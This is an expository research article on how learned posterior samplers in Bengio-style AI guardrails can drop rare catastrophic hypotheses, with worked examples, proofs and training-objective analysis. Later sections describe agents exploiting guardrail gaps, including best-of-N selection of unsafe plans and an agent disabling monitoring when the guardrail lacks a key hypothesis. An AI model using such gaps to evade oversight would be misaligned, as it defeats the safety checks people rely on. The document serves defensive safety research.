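# How learned posterior samplers lose rare catastrophic hypotheses, and how to check for it

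## Learned posterior samplers and the guardrails that use them

A learned posterior sampler is a neural network that proposes explanations for a body of data, each about as often as the evidence warrants. Researchers build such networks because the exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute. Since 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a changing group of co-authors have proposed using them in guardrails that block an AI system's actions when they look too dangerous. The guardrail samples many explanations of how the world works, computes how probable a disaster is under each one if the action is taken, and allows the action if the combined probability is low. If the network almost never proposes the one explanation under which an action is catastrophic, the guardrail computes a low probability of disaster and allows the action.

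### Hypotheses and their probabilities

A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how the world works, precise enough to assign probabilities to outcomes, including harm. It might be a computer program, a list of statements in plain language, or a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects). Each hypothesis has a prior probability, its weight before any data are considered. In the 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every bit needed to write the hypothesis down, so shorter hypotheses get higher priors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a longer statement of the same research plan, gives the example of ten extra bits, which cut the prior by a factor of 1,024.

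Data then reweight the hypotheses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that in fact turned up. Multiply prior by likelihood, divide by the sum of those products over every hypothesis, and the result is the posterior:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) ÷ Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

The letter p stands for this exact posterior, and q for a network's approximation to it.

Data usually fit more than one hypothesis. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest case, in which two quantities X and Y are correlated because either X causes Y or Y causes X. No amount of passive observation can generally show which is true, yet the two hypotheses predict different results from intervening on X. A system that settles on one of them can fit all its data perfectly and still be confidently wrong about an action, an error it can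 avoid by keeping the whole posterior.

The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator sums prior times likelihood over every hypothesis, even though that product is often easy to compute for a single one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the example of wet grass. Rain makes the grass wet with some known probability, but calculating the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over every other weather condition and every unmentioned cause, such as sprinklers. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, face the same problem with causal graphs that contain no loops. There are 25 such graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

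### Sampling instead of summing

A guardrail doesn't need the full posterior if it has a good sample from it, meaning hundreds or thousands of hypotheses drawn with the right frequencies. The older way to get one is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some hypothesis and makes small random changes, favouring those that raise prior times likelihood. In the long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. But when good hypotheses are far apart with poor ones in between, the time to cross from one to another can grow exponentially, as Jain and colleagues explain. New observations also require a new run, a drawback that Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, find in both MCMC and ordinary variational inference.

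Amortized inference replaces the repeated search with one long training run. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes this as shifting the computing burden from deployment to upfront training, after which each new data set requires almost no computation. That speed is almost essential for a guardrail that must evaluate every action an AI agent proposes. A network can also generalize. Jain and colleagues point out that if three clusters of good hypotheses sit at three corners of a rectangle, a learner may predict a fourth at the remaining corner without having visited it. But any hypothesis that the network neither found nor predicted during training stays missing for every later question, unless someone resumes the search at run time, which Bengio suggests doing when a decision is hard.

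A variational sampler approximates the posterior with a distribution that is easy to draw from, chosen from a family such as bell curves with adjustable centers and widths. One tunes these settings to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior, then uses it in the posterior's place. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) reviews this method for statisticians. Traditionally the tuning starts afresh for each data point, as the survey *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) notes. In the amortized version, a network takes the data as input and returns the settings. The family limits what the sampler can express, since a curve with one hump cannot reproduce a posterior with several. The measure of closeness determines which humps the fit misses, and the usual measure, reverse KL, allows it to miss most of them.

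A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds each hypothesis piece by piece. The version that Deleu and colleagues designed for causal graphs starts with a set of variables and no arrows between them. At each step, the network outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow it could add, and a filter removes arrows that are already present or would close a loop. The sampler draws steps at random from these probabilities until it draws "stop", and the finished graph is one sampled hypothesis. Every graph has a reward, here prior times likelihood, and training adjusts the step probabilities until the chance of ending at a graph is proportional to its reward. Perfect training would therefore give exact draws from the posterior without anyone having to sum the rewards over all graphs. The adjustment is intricate because a graph with five arrows can be built in 120 different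 orders, and the probabilities of those orders must add up to the right total. Deleu and colleagues found the approximation accurate on small graphs, where they could compare it with the exact posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cautions that researchers had so far tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains.

The literature has shifted on whether GFlowNets avoid the mode dropping seen in variational samplers. A mode is a hypothesis, or a cluster of similar ones, with more posterior probability than its surroundings. Mode dropping means that the sampler gives near-zero probability to a mode whose posterior probability is small but not negligible. In 2023 Jain and colleagues presented GFlowNets as an answer to mode dropping because their training can use hypotheses from any source, which leaves room for exploration. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues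 (2024) wrote in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* that a GFlowNet may also come to concentrate on one mode during training, and Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) report in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* that this happens often in practice. The two positions are compatible because a GFlowNet with zero training error everywhere matches the posterior, but a training run directly corrects the network only on the hypotheses it visits.

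### From sampled hypotheses to a yes or no

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a guardrail could use such a sample. They take a definition of harm as given and treat harm as an event that either happens or does not. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail draws hypotheses from q and computes the probability under each one that the action would cause harm in that situation. It then combines these probabilities into one estimate and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C.

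They compare the combining step to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, one of which is correct. The posterior predictive guardrail lets the members vote with weights equal to their theories' posterior probabilities, so its estimate is the weighted average of the predicted harm. This works badly if the member with the correct theory is in a small minority. The cautious guardrail instead uses the prediction of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a share α, the plausibility cutoff, of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. For exact posteriors, and under conditions that include a nonzero prior on the true theory, they prove upper bounds on the true probability of harm.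 They list correcting for the errors of a learned q as an open problem.

Suppose an AI agent plans to install new control software at a water treatment plant. Under hypothesis A, the software behaves as documented, and under hypothesis B, it has a minor timing fault. Under hypothesis K, it shares a component with the chemical dosing system and may well poison the water supply. The threshold C is 0.001.

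| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.000045 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.005135, about five times the threshold, so a posterior predictive guardrail that uses the exact posterior blocks the installation. K has only 1 percent of the posterior probability but contributes 97 percent of the total. Removing K and dividing its probability between A and B lowers the estimate to about 0.00014, well below the threshold.

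The cautious guardrail's result depends on α. Each hypothesis's share of the mass at or above its rank is 100 percent for A, about 9 percent for B (0.09 out of 0.99), and 1 percent for K. If α is 0.01 or lower, K counts as plausible, the estimate is 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 0.05, K is excluded, the worst remaining prediction is B's 0.0005, and the cautious guardrail approves an action that the averaging one rejects. Excluding K this way is at least a decision somebody made by setting α. A sampler that drops K removes it from both guardrails without anyone deciding to exclude it.

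### Which errors matter

Bengio sorts the errors of a learned sampler into missing modes, spurious modes and locally inaccurate probabilities. He worries least about inaccurate probabilities, where the network has the right hypotheses but assigns them slightly wrong probabilities. Further training can reduce these errors, and the remaining training error gives a basis for confidence intervals around the guardrail's estimate. A spurious mode is an incorrect hypothesis that the network treats as plausible. It may cause the guardrail to reject a harmless action, but the correct hypothesis is still among those the network considers. Spurious modes also tend to be found, because the network samples them, someone checks them against the data, and the mismatch becomes a training signal.

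None of this helps with missing modes, which Bengio calls "the really serious danger". They make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm, though he adds that this happens less often than with a system that commits to a single hypothesis. Drawing from the network does not reveal them, because a hypothesis with a tiny q hardly ever comes up, and unless it is drawn, it is not compared with the data and the error is not corrected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. They can infer from the mountains already climbed where others might be, but they can't know that the list is complete without standing on every spot on the map.

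Bengio's relaxed view of the other two errors fits the rule he has in mind, which rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, but it fits an averaging guardrail less well. The probabilities in q must sum to one, so a spurious mode takes probability away from real hypotheses. Suppose the network puts 90 percent of its probability on a spurious hypothesis that predicts no harm and divides the rest among A, B and K in their correct proportions. The estimate falls to a tenth of its proper value, 0.0005, and the dangerous action passes even though the network still sometimes draws K.

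His definition of a missing mode is also too narrow. It covers hypotheses whose exact posterior probability is large but whose probability is small in the network's estimate. K, at 1 percent, would hardly qualify, so a developer could drop it and still report that the sampler had found every important explanation, even though K decides the verdict in the water plant. For a guardrail, the definition should cover any hypothesis whose posterior probability, multiplied by the harm it predicts, is large compared with C. That includes improbable hypotheses that predict disaster, which are also the easiest for a sampler to lose because random draws turn them up least often during training.

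### Missing mass

Calling a mode "missing" or "present" is too coarse when a network can give K any probability between zero and 0.01. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, a study of neural samplers for numerical targets, uses a continuous measure instead. The missing mass M is the total probability that the sampler under-assigns:

M = Σ max(p − q, 0)

The sum runs over hypotheses, or over clusters of similar ones. Since p and q each add up to one, q's total shortfall relative to p equals its total excess, so M is the total variation distance between them. It is 0 for a perfect sampler and 1 for a sampler whose distribution doesn't overlap with the posterior at all.

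Xu divides M into two parts. The first is lost support, the mass of modes to which q gives zero probability. The second comes from modes that the sampler reaches too rarely. For neural networks, the two can be hard to tell apart. If a network gives K a probability of one in a million, K is still in its support, but anyone who estimates q by counting a few thousand draws will almost certainly record a zero.

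M alone is a poor measure of danger. Suppose one sampler gives K a probability of one in a million and is otherwise correct, while another gives K its proper 0.01 but moves 0.10 of probability from A to B. The second sampler has ten times the missing mass of the first (0.10 against 0.01), yet a guardrail using it computes an average harm probability of 0.005175 and blocks the dangerous software, which a guardrail using the first would pass. Harm-weighted missing mass multiplies each hypothesis's shortfall by the harm probability that hypothesis predicts, then adds up the results. It is 0.005 for the first sampler and 0.00001 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first as more dangerous.

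### What looks like mode dropping but is not

A guardrail can fail to consider K, or whatever the true danger is, for reasons unrelated to a defective sampler, and these require different remedies.

The truth may lie outside the hypothesis space. For example, the plant's real hazard may be an interaction that the language for writing hypotheses cannot express. Then p gives the truth no probability, so the guardrail can be wrong even with a flawless sampler, whose missing mass is zero. More training does not help; someone has to enlarge the space. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that, with enough independent data, the posterior will then concentrate on the available theories that best match the distribution of the data, but those theories may still match poorly on rare harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents the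 latest design from the research organisation LawZero, likewise distinguishes errors in the posterior, which can come from misspecification, scarce data or a bad prior, from errors in the network's approximation of it, which come from limits on computing power.

The data may also have ruled the hypothesis out. Suppose engineers make 20 further observations at the plant, and K gives each of them half the probability that A and B do. K's posterior odds shrink by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, and its probability falls from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 100 million. A sampler that never draws K is then working correctly, but its output is identical to that of a sampler that has dropped a plausible hypothesis, so engineers can't tell the two apart from the draws. They can check the network directly, but only on hypotheses that someone has thought of. Dividing K's prior times likelihood by A's gives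 the ratio of their posterior probabilities without the intractable sum, and the network's probabilities for K and A should have the same ratio. In the original example, before the 20 further observations, the correct ratio is about 0.011. A network that gives K a probability of one in a million there is off by a factor of ten thousand.

Finally, the sampler may be correct and the sample too small. The chance that n independent draws all miss a hypothesis with probability q is (1 − q)ⁿ. With exact sampling, 100 draws miss K 37 percent of the time, and an averaging guardrail that relies on 100 draws would approve the water plant software in more than a third of its runs. To see K at least once with 95 percent probability, n must satisfy

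1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which takes 299 draws. As a rule of thumb the number is three divided by the probability of the hypothesis. If the network gives K one in a million, the same 95 percent chance takes about 3 million draws.

More draws correct the error from a small sample when they come from p, because the average then approaches the value under p. If the network has dropped K, the average approaches the value under q, which is wrong, and more draws only reduce the spread around that wrong value. In a large sample, drawing K once by chance barely changes the average. One appearance of K among 299 draws adds 0.0017 to the estimate, enough to block the action by itself, but one among 3 million adds less than 0.0000002, so the guardrail allows the software to be installed.

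## How much a guardrail loses when one hypothesis is missing

In the water plant example, dropping hypothesis K lowers the averaging guardrail's estimate by a factor of about 38, to below the threshold C of 0.001. Dropping hypothesis B, which has nine times K's posterior probability but predicts little harm, only raises the estimate slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0056, because K receives part of B's probability.

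A short calculation separates the omissions that matter from those that don't. Let h(K) be the probability of harm under K, and let r be the average harm under all the other hypotheses. With K included, the average is

(1 − p(K)) × r + p(K) × h(K)

and without K it is r. The omission changes the verdict when r is at or below C and the full average is above C. At the plant, r is 0.000136, so K decides the verdict as long as its posterior probability exceeds about 0.0017. It could be almost six times less probable than it is and still matter. A hypothesis that predicts certain disaster needs a posterior of only about 0.0009.

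Losing one hypothesis less probable than that cannot change an averaging guardrail's verdict, but a sampler that loses several can change it. For example, a hundred hypotheses that each have a posterior of 0.0001 and predict certain disaster by different routes together add 0.01 to the average.

### The cautious guardrails fall further

In their 2024 work on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues derive two guardrails that rely on a single pessimistic hypothesis instead of an average. One is the cautious guardrail, with its plausibility cutoff α. The other, called the product guardrail here, multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the harm it predicts and selects the hypothesis with the largest product. The guardrail's estimate is that hypothesis's predicted harm, not the product.

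| Guardrail | Estimate with K | Estimate without K | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.005135 | 0.000136 | 38 |
| Cautious, α = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

Without K, all three guardrails approve the software. The cautious guardrail uses B, the more pessimistic of the two remaining hypotheses. The product guardrail uses A, whose product is twice B's, and gives a lower estimate than plain averaging does.

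The guardrails rank differently if the network underweights K without dropping it. The averaging guardrail still blocks the software when the network gives K a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.01. The product guardrail still blocks it at 0.0002, because K's product remains the largest. With α at 0.005, the cautious guardrail's estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.0005 as soon as the network's probability for K falls below α. A pessimistic guardrail can therefore compensate for a hypothesis with too little weight, provided that it finds the hypothesis. At a probability of 0.0002, it needs about 15,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding K.

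### Harm-weighted missing mass

For an averaging guardrail, harm-weighted missing mass limits the damage from every omission and underweighting combined. In symbols, it is

M_h = Σ max(p − q, 0) × h

where h is the harm probability that each hypothesis predicts for the action under consideration. The difference between the exact average and the network's average is

Σ p × h − Σ q × h = M_h − Σ max(q − p, 0) × h

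The last sum is never negative, so the network's estimate can fall short by at most M_h. When the sampler drops K, M_h is 0.005 and the actual shortfall is 0.0049986. The tiny difference comes from the harm that A and B predict, since they receive K's probability. Anyone who could estimate M_h could lower the threshold to compensate. This bound does not apply to the cautious guardrails, whose estimates fall by about 0.5 at the same M_h.

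M_h depends on the action, but the plain missing mass M does not. A sampler without K has an M_h of 0.005 for the new control software and close to zero for repainting the fence. M_h cannot exceed M because h is at most 1.

That ceiling also applies to a whole series of actions, if h stands for the probability that at least one of them causes harm. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of poisoning the water if K is true. Then K adds 0.00999 to the probability of disaster, almost its entire posterior probability of 0.01. A hundred more actions could add almost nothing, because K can't add more than its posterior probability. M therefore limits how much missing hypotheses can add to the probability of harm over a system's lifetime.

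### Where the proofs need the true hypothesis

These calculations treat the exact posterior as the standard. The theorems behind the cautious guardrails go further and bound the harm probability under whichever hypothesis is true, here T. Each proof has a step that fails if T is missing from the set the guardrail searches.

Proposition 3.3 supports the product guardrail. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the possible theories are countable and all make different predictions, and that T is one of them with a nonzero prior. Under these assumptions, after some finite number N of observations, the theory with the largest product predicts at least as much harm as T does. The proof starts from a classical theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, by which the posterior concentrates on T as data accumulate, so that past N no theory is more probable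 than T. Call the theory with the largest product S. Then

p(T) × h(S) ≥ p(S) × h(S) ≥ p(T) × h(T)

The left inequality holds because T has the highest posterior. The right one holds because S has the largest product of all hypotheses, including T. Dividing by p(T) gives h(S) ≥ h(T). If the guardrail searches only the hypotheses that a network proposes, and the network doesn't propose T, then S has the largest product only among the proposed hypotheses, and the right inequality can fail.

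Proposition 3.3 does not specify how large N is. If K is true, the plant has not reached N, since K has only 1 percent of the posterior. A sampler can most easily lose K in this early period, when the proposition guarantees nothing even with exact posteriors. Later, T is the most probable theory, and even crude checks might catch a sampler that dropped it.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 support the cautious guardrail and hold even when observations depend on one another, as when an agent's past actions determine what it observes next. They again assume countably many theories and a nonzero prior for T, but the theories no longer have to differ. The developer chooses an acceptable failure probability δ. If α is smaller than δ times T's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, T stays in the plausible set at every step (Proposition 4.4). The highest harm prediction in the set is then at least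 as high as T's (Proposition 4.5).

The argument depends on a limit to how misleading the data can be. When T generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to the price of a stock that never makes money in expectation. The chance that the price ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise buying the stock and waiting would be profitable. So with probability at least 1 − δ, T's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. That keeps it above α, so T belongs to the plausible set, which includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. Proposition 4.5 then follows because the maximum of a set is at least as large as any member. This last step fails if the sampler has left T out.

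These conditions require a very small α. For a 95 percent guarantee with the table's α of 0.01, T's prior would have to exceed 20 percent. If T takes ten bits to write down and has a prior of 1/1,024, α must be below 0.00005. T's posterior could then be almost that low, and even a perfect sampler would need about 60,000 draws for a good chance of producing T once. A 50-bit theory would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ draws. T's posterior will usually be much higher than this worst case, but Bengio and colleagues construct an example showing that the guaranteed minimum cannot be raised in general. A guardrail that relies on the guarantee therefore needs a search aimed at hypotheses that predict harm instead of random draws.

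They also remark that approximating the plausible set "is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". One reason is that a theory's membership depends on its rank and on the total probability of all the likelier theories, so an error in one theory's posterior can change whether others belong. The set can also be large. Each new member raises the running total of probability by at least a factor of 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 1 percent and α is 0.00005, the set can have up to about 92,000 members, any of which could have the highest harm prediction.

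Proposition 4.3 bounds the true harm without using the plausible set. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by the product of δ and T's prior. At the water plant, with δ at 0.05 and a prior of 1/1,024, the bound is about 102, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game of chance. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms. Each arm carries a visible string of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden string of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both strings have a one, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings is a hypothesis. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all of them and updates after every reward.

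An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit, which is set near the average reward expected from the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous. This is meant to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with high expected rewards. A guardrail removes any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if no arm remains.

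The experiment compared the averaging, product and cautious guardrails with a "cheating" guardrail that used the true hidden string, over 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when C was small but many at C = 0.1. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 25 steps with a 10 percent risk each give a 93 percent chance of an explosion.
- The averaging guardrail had no explosions at small C. At larger C it had many, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.
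- With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected nearly everything, so it had few explosions and earned little, even at large C. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and had many explosions. In between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail.
- The product guardrail was about as restrictive as the cautious one with a low α, although the game violates its assumption of independent data.

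None of this tests a sampler that drops hypotheses, because Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* uses toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations. The closest test is raising α, which removes improbable theories from the guardrail's consideration until, at α = 1, only the most probable one is left. Explosions became more frequent as α rose, which supports the view that the improbable theories had helped prevent them. The analogy is loose, though, because the cutoff discards theories in a known order, starting with the least probable, whereas a neural network may lose a fairly probable theory and keep a less probable one.

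Bengio and colleagues also took a second measurement, which may be more useful for judging a sampler. With no guardrail in force and an agent choosing arms uniformly at random, they counted how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. At large α, this happened more often than the theory guarantees, but for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. Less dangerous actions accounted for the high overall rate. A developer who reported only that rate would have missed the guardrail's failure on the actions it is meant to stop.

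### Why agents end up at the omission

A randomly chosen action may be very unlikely to reveal a missing hypothesis. But an agent does not choose its actions at random, and its choices can concentrate where the guardrail is wrong even if the agent knows nothing about the guardrail.

The water plant agent, for example, might compare thousands of plans for running the plant more cheaply. Some save money by sharing components with the chemical dosing system, which is dangerous only if K is true. A guardrail that includes K would reject these plans, but one without K approves them along with the safe ones. The agent then chooses the cheapest approved plan. The guardrail has already removed the plans that A or B predicts are dangerous, so if less safe plans tend to cost less, the cheapest ones left are likely to be those that only K predicts are dangerous.

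Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this arrangement for AI systems that generate N candidate answers, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose a fraction ε of candidates is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe candidate. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at least

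1 − (1 − ε)^N

If one plan in a thousand is of this kind, a random choice picks one 0.1 percent of the time. Choosing the best of N plans picks one 63 percent of the time when N is 1,000 and more than 99 percent of the time when N is 5,000. However small the filter's average error is, a large enough N makes such a pick likely. In their language-model experiments, too, unsafe answers that had passed the filter outranked all safe candidates more often as N grew.

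This effect depends on the link between reward and danger. A larger N does not produce it if safe plans fill the top of the ranking. Less greedy selection also helps. Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of an unsafe choice that holds for any N when selection stays close to a random choice among the accepted candidates. For example, if one accepted plan in a thousand is unsafe, and selection makes its chosen plans ten times likelier, on average, than random choice would, that probability stays below 10 percent. However, only a better filter can remove the unsafe plans from the accepted set.

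Similar effects appear wherever someone optimizes against an imperfect model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) relates them to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that policies derived from an estimated model can fail once people adapt to them. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, cites the "optimizer's curse", which is that the option a model ranks highest is likely to be overrated, even if the model's errors average out to zero for every option. Such options typically lie outside the training data, where training has also done the least to teach a sampler which hypotheses matter.

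Tests on ordinary cases can miss the problem. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), robots planned by searching for movements that a learned scorer rated highly. Searching harder reduced true performance on every task but one, and the usual checks on held-out data gave no warning. For a guardrail, this suggests measuring M_h on the actions that the agent proposes after searching. If one plan in a thousand has an M_h of 0.005 and the rest have none, the average over random plans is 0.000005, but the agent may well select the plan with 0.005.

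How much an agent can gain depends mostly on the ratio of p to q. When an averaging guardrail approves an action, the exact average harm is at most C multiplied by the largest value of p/q among the hypotheses. If a sampler gives A a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the exact average harm is at most 1.125 times C, however well the agent searches. If a sampler gives K a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 10,000, so this bound offers no useful protection. The remaining bound is C + M, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the intended threshold.

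Evidence from training language models is more mixed than the theory might suggest. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models based on how likely a commercial safety judge thought their answers were to be harmful. They then used a second judge to find harmful answers that the first had confidently passed. These answers became rarer in all 11 training runs, significantly so in seven. Harm that the first judge could detect mostly fell faster, so the harm it missed made up a growing share of what remained.

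When the reward was instead pass or fail, with the threshold at a harm probability of 0.5, confidently passed harm increased significantly in both runs. A plausible explanation is that a graded reward still favours safer answers after they pass, whereas a pass/fail reward does not. Guardrail verdicts are also pass/fail, so training an agent on them may be closer to this case than to the graded one. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from two runs with one model, and the judge is a text classifier with no explicit hypotheses.

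### When the planner has the same gap

In February 2024, Bengio offered a partial reply to the worry about exploitation. In the design he described then, the same network supplies the posterior for choosing actions and for rejecting dangerous ones, so a hypothesis missing from the veto is also missing from the planner. A planner that gives K no probability cannot deliberately poison the water by the route K describes.

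This rules out one kind of exploitation, but the agent can still choose the dangerous software because it is cheap. That can even be more likely when the planner and the guardrail both lack K. Suppose the planner values the installation at 1 and counts a poisoning as a loss of 1,000. With K, the expected value is 1 − 5.135, about −4.1, so the planner does not propose the installation. Without K, the value is about 0.86, so the planner proposes it and the guardrail approves. For a planner that cares about avoiding harm, knowing K would have been a second safeguard. Bengio's reply is strongest for a planner that is indifferent to harm or wants it, since that planner would use K as instructions for causing harm.

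The reply also assumes an arrangement that later proposals do not require. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a guardrail in which one AI evaluates another's proposed actions. *Introducing LawZero* describes using the "Scientist AI", Bengio's name for a predictor without goals of its own, as a guardrail for separate, untrusted agents. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues also allows a system to combine a guardrail with an untrusted agent. Such an agent is trained separately and may well have learned about the shared component. The 2024 harm-bound paper leaves open how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

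Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that separate systems may still share some gaps. Their judge confidently passed 30 harmful answers in a human-labelled test set, and another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, confidently passed 15 of the same 30. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about three. An agent might therefore lack many of the hypotheses that its guardrail lacks, but if the overlap is around one half, it could still exploit many of the guardrail's gaps.

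An agent could benefit particularly if the sampler lost the theory that harm counts whether or not the monitoring system records it. Bengio and colleagues consider this theory alongside one that differs only in counting recorded harm alone. As long as the monitoring works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both until the monitoring first fails, so the guardrail can reject an attempt to tamper with the monitoring if the first theory treats tampering as harmful. A sampler that has lost this theory predicts all the recorded data just as well as before, so checking its predictions against the records would not reveal the loss, and the guardrail would let an agent disable the monitoring.

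In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues give a different answer to the broader worry. They argue that major harm usually requires a guardrail to make many mistakes that fit together, which is unlikely if nothing in training rewards such a pattern. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the possible predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

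When a hypothesis is missing, the sampler's errors are far from independent. Suppose the sampler has dropped the hypothesis that a certain warm, agreeable style of reply gradually harms vulnerable users. That one error makes it misjudge every reply in that style, for every user. If 1 percent of predictors have this gap, about 1 percent make all 10,000 mistakes, and this requires no hidden goal. The safety case excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a dropped hypothesis is an honest mistake whose effects look coordinated.

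Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the network will be accurate, assuming that with enough training its errors become rare among the questions it receives in deployment. They acknowledge that the network may still be overconfident on some rare questions after any finite amount of training. An agent that keeps revising rejected plans until one passes can make those questions come up often.

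## How training objectives penalize an omitted hypothesis

Training a sampler means adjusting a network's weights to lower an objective, a number that measures how far the sampler's distribution q is from the posterior p. Every objective discussed below reaches its minimum when q equals p, so a flexible enough network would include K if training were perfect. Real training stops short of the minimum, so whether the sampler recovers an omitted K depends on how much omitting K raises the objective, and on whether the values computed during training ever reflect that increase.

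### Reverse KL

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of q/p over the sampler's own draws:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q × ln(q/p)

Suppose a sampler drops a mode with posterior probability ε and keeps everything else in proportion. Each remaining hypothesis then has q = p/(1 − ε), so its log ratio is −ln(1 − ε). The dropped mode adds nothing to the sum, because its q is zero. The average of a constant is that constant, so

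KL(q‖p) = −ln(1 − ε)

For K, the penalty is 0.01005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula doesn't include the harm that K predicts, so dropping a 1 percent hypothesis about the colour of the plant's fence would carry the same penalty. For small ε the penalty is roughly ε. Dropping a hypothesis that predicts disaster with certainty and has a posterior of 0.0009, just enough to determine the averaging guardrail's result, therefore carries a penalty of about 0.0009 nats.

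Moving 0.10 of probability from A to B barely affects the guardrail but gives a reverse KL of 0.048 nats. A developer who chose between these two samplers by reverse KL would pick the one without K.

The slope of the objective matters as much as its size. A network usually computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If every hypothesis has its own freely adjustable score, the upward pull of reverse KL on K's score is

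q(K) × [ln(p(K)/q(K)) + KL(q‖p)]

At a q(K) of one in a million, the pull is 0.0000092. The pull is multiplied by q(K), so it shrinks as the model gives K less probability, and training does the least to restore the hypotheses the model has most nearly lost. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same property, that reverse KL penalizes a model only where the model places probability.

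### Forward KL

Forward KL swaps the two distributions and averages over draws from the posterior:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

If q(K) is exactly zero, the forward KL is infinite, which is why forward KL is called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. But a network that converts scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero. If it gives K a probability of one in a million, K contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000), or 0.092 nats. A and B subtract about 0.010 because their probabilities are slightly too high, leaving a total of 0.082. Each further tenfold cut in K's probability adds only 0.023. The total would not reach 1 nat until K's probability fell to about 10⁻⁴⁶.

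Forward KL ranks the two samplers correctly, giving 0.082 for the one that omits K and 0.039 for the one that shifts probability from A to B. These values differ by only a factor of two, while the samplers' harm-weighted missing mass differs by a factor of 500. Forward KL's bigger advantage is the upward gradient signal on K's score, which is p(K) − q(K), or about 0.01. This signal is some 1,100 times stronger than under reverse KL, and it does not fade as K disappears.

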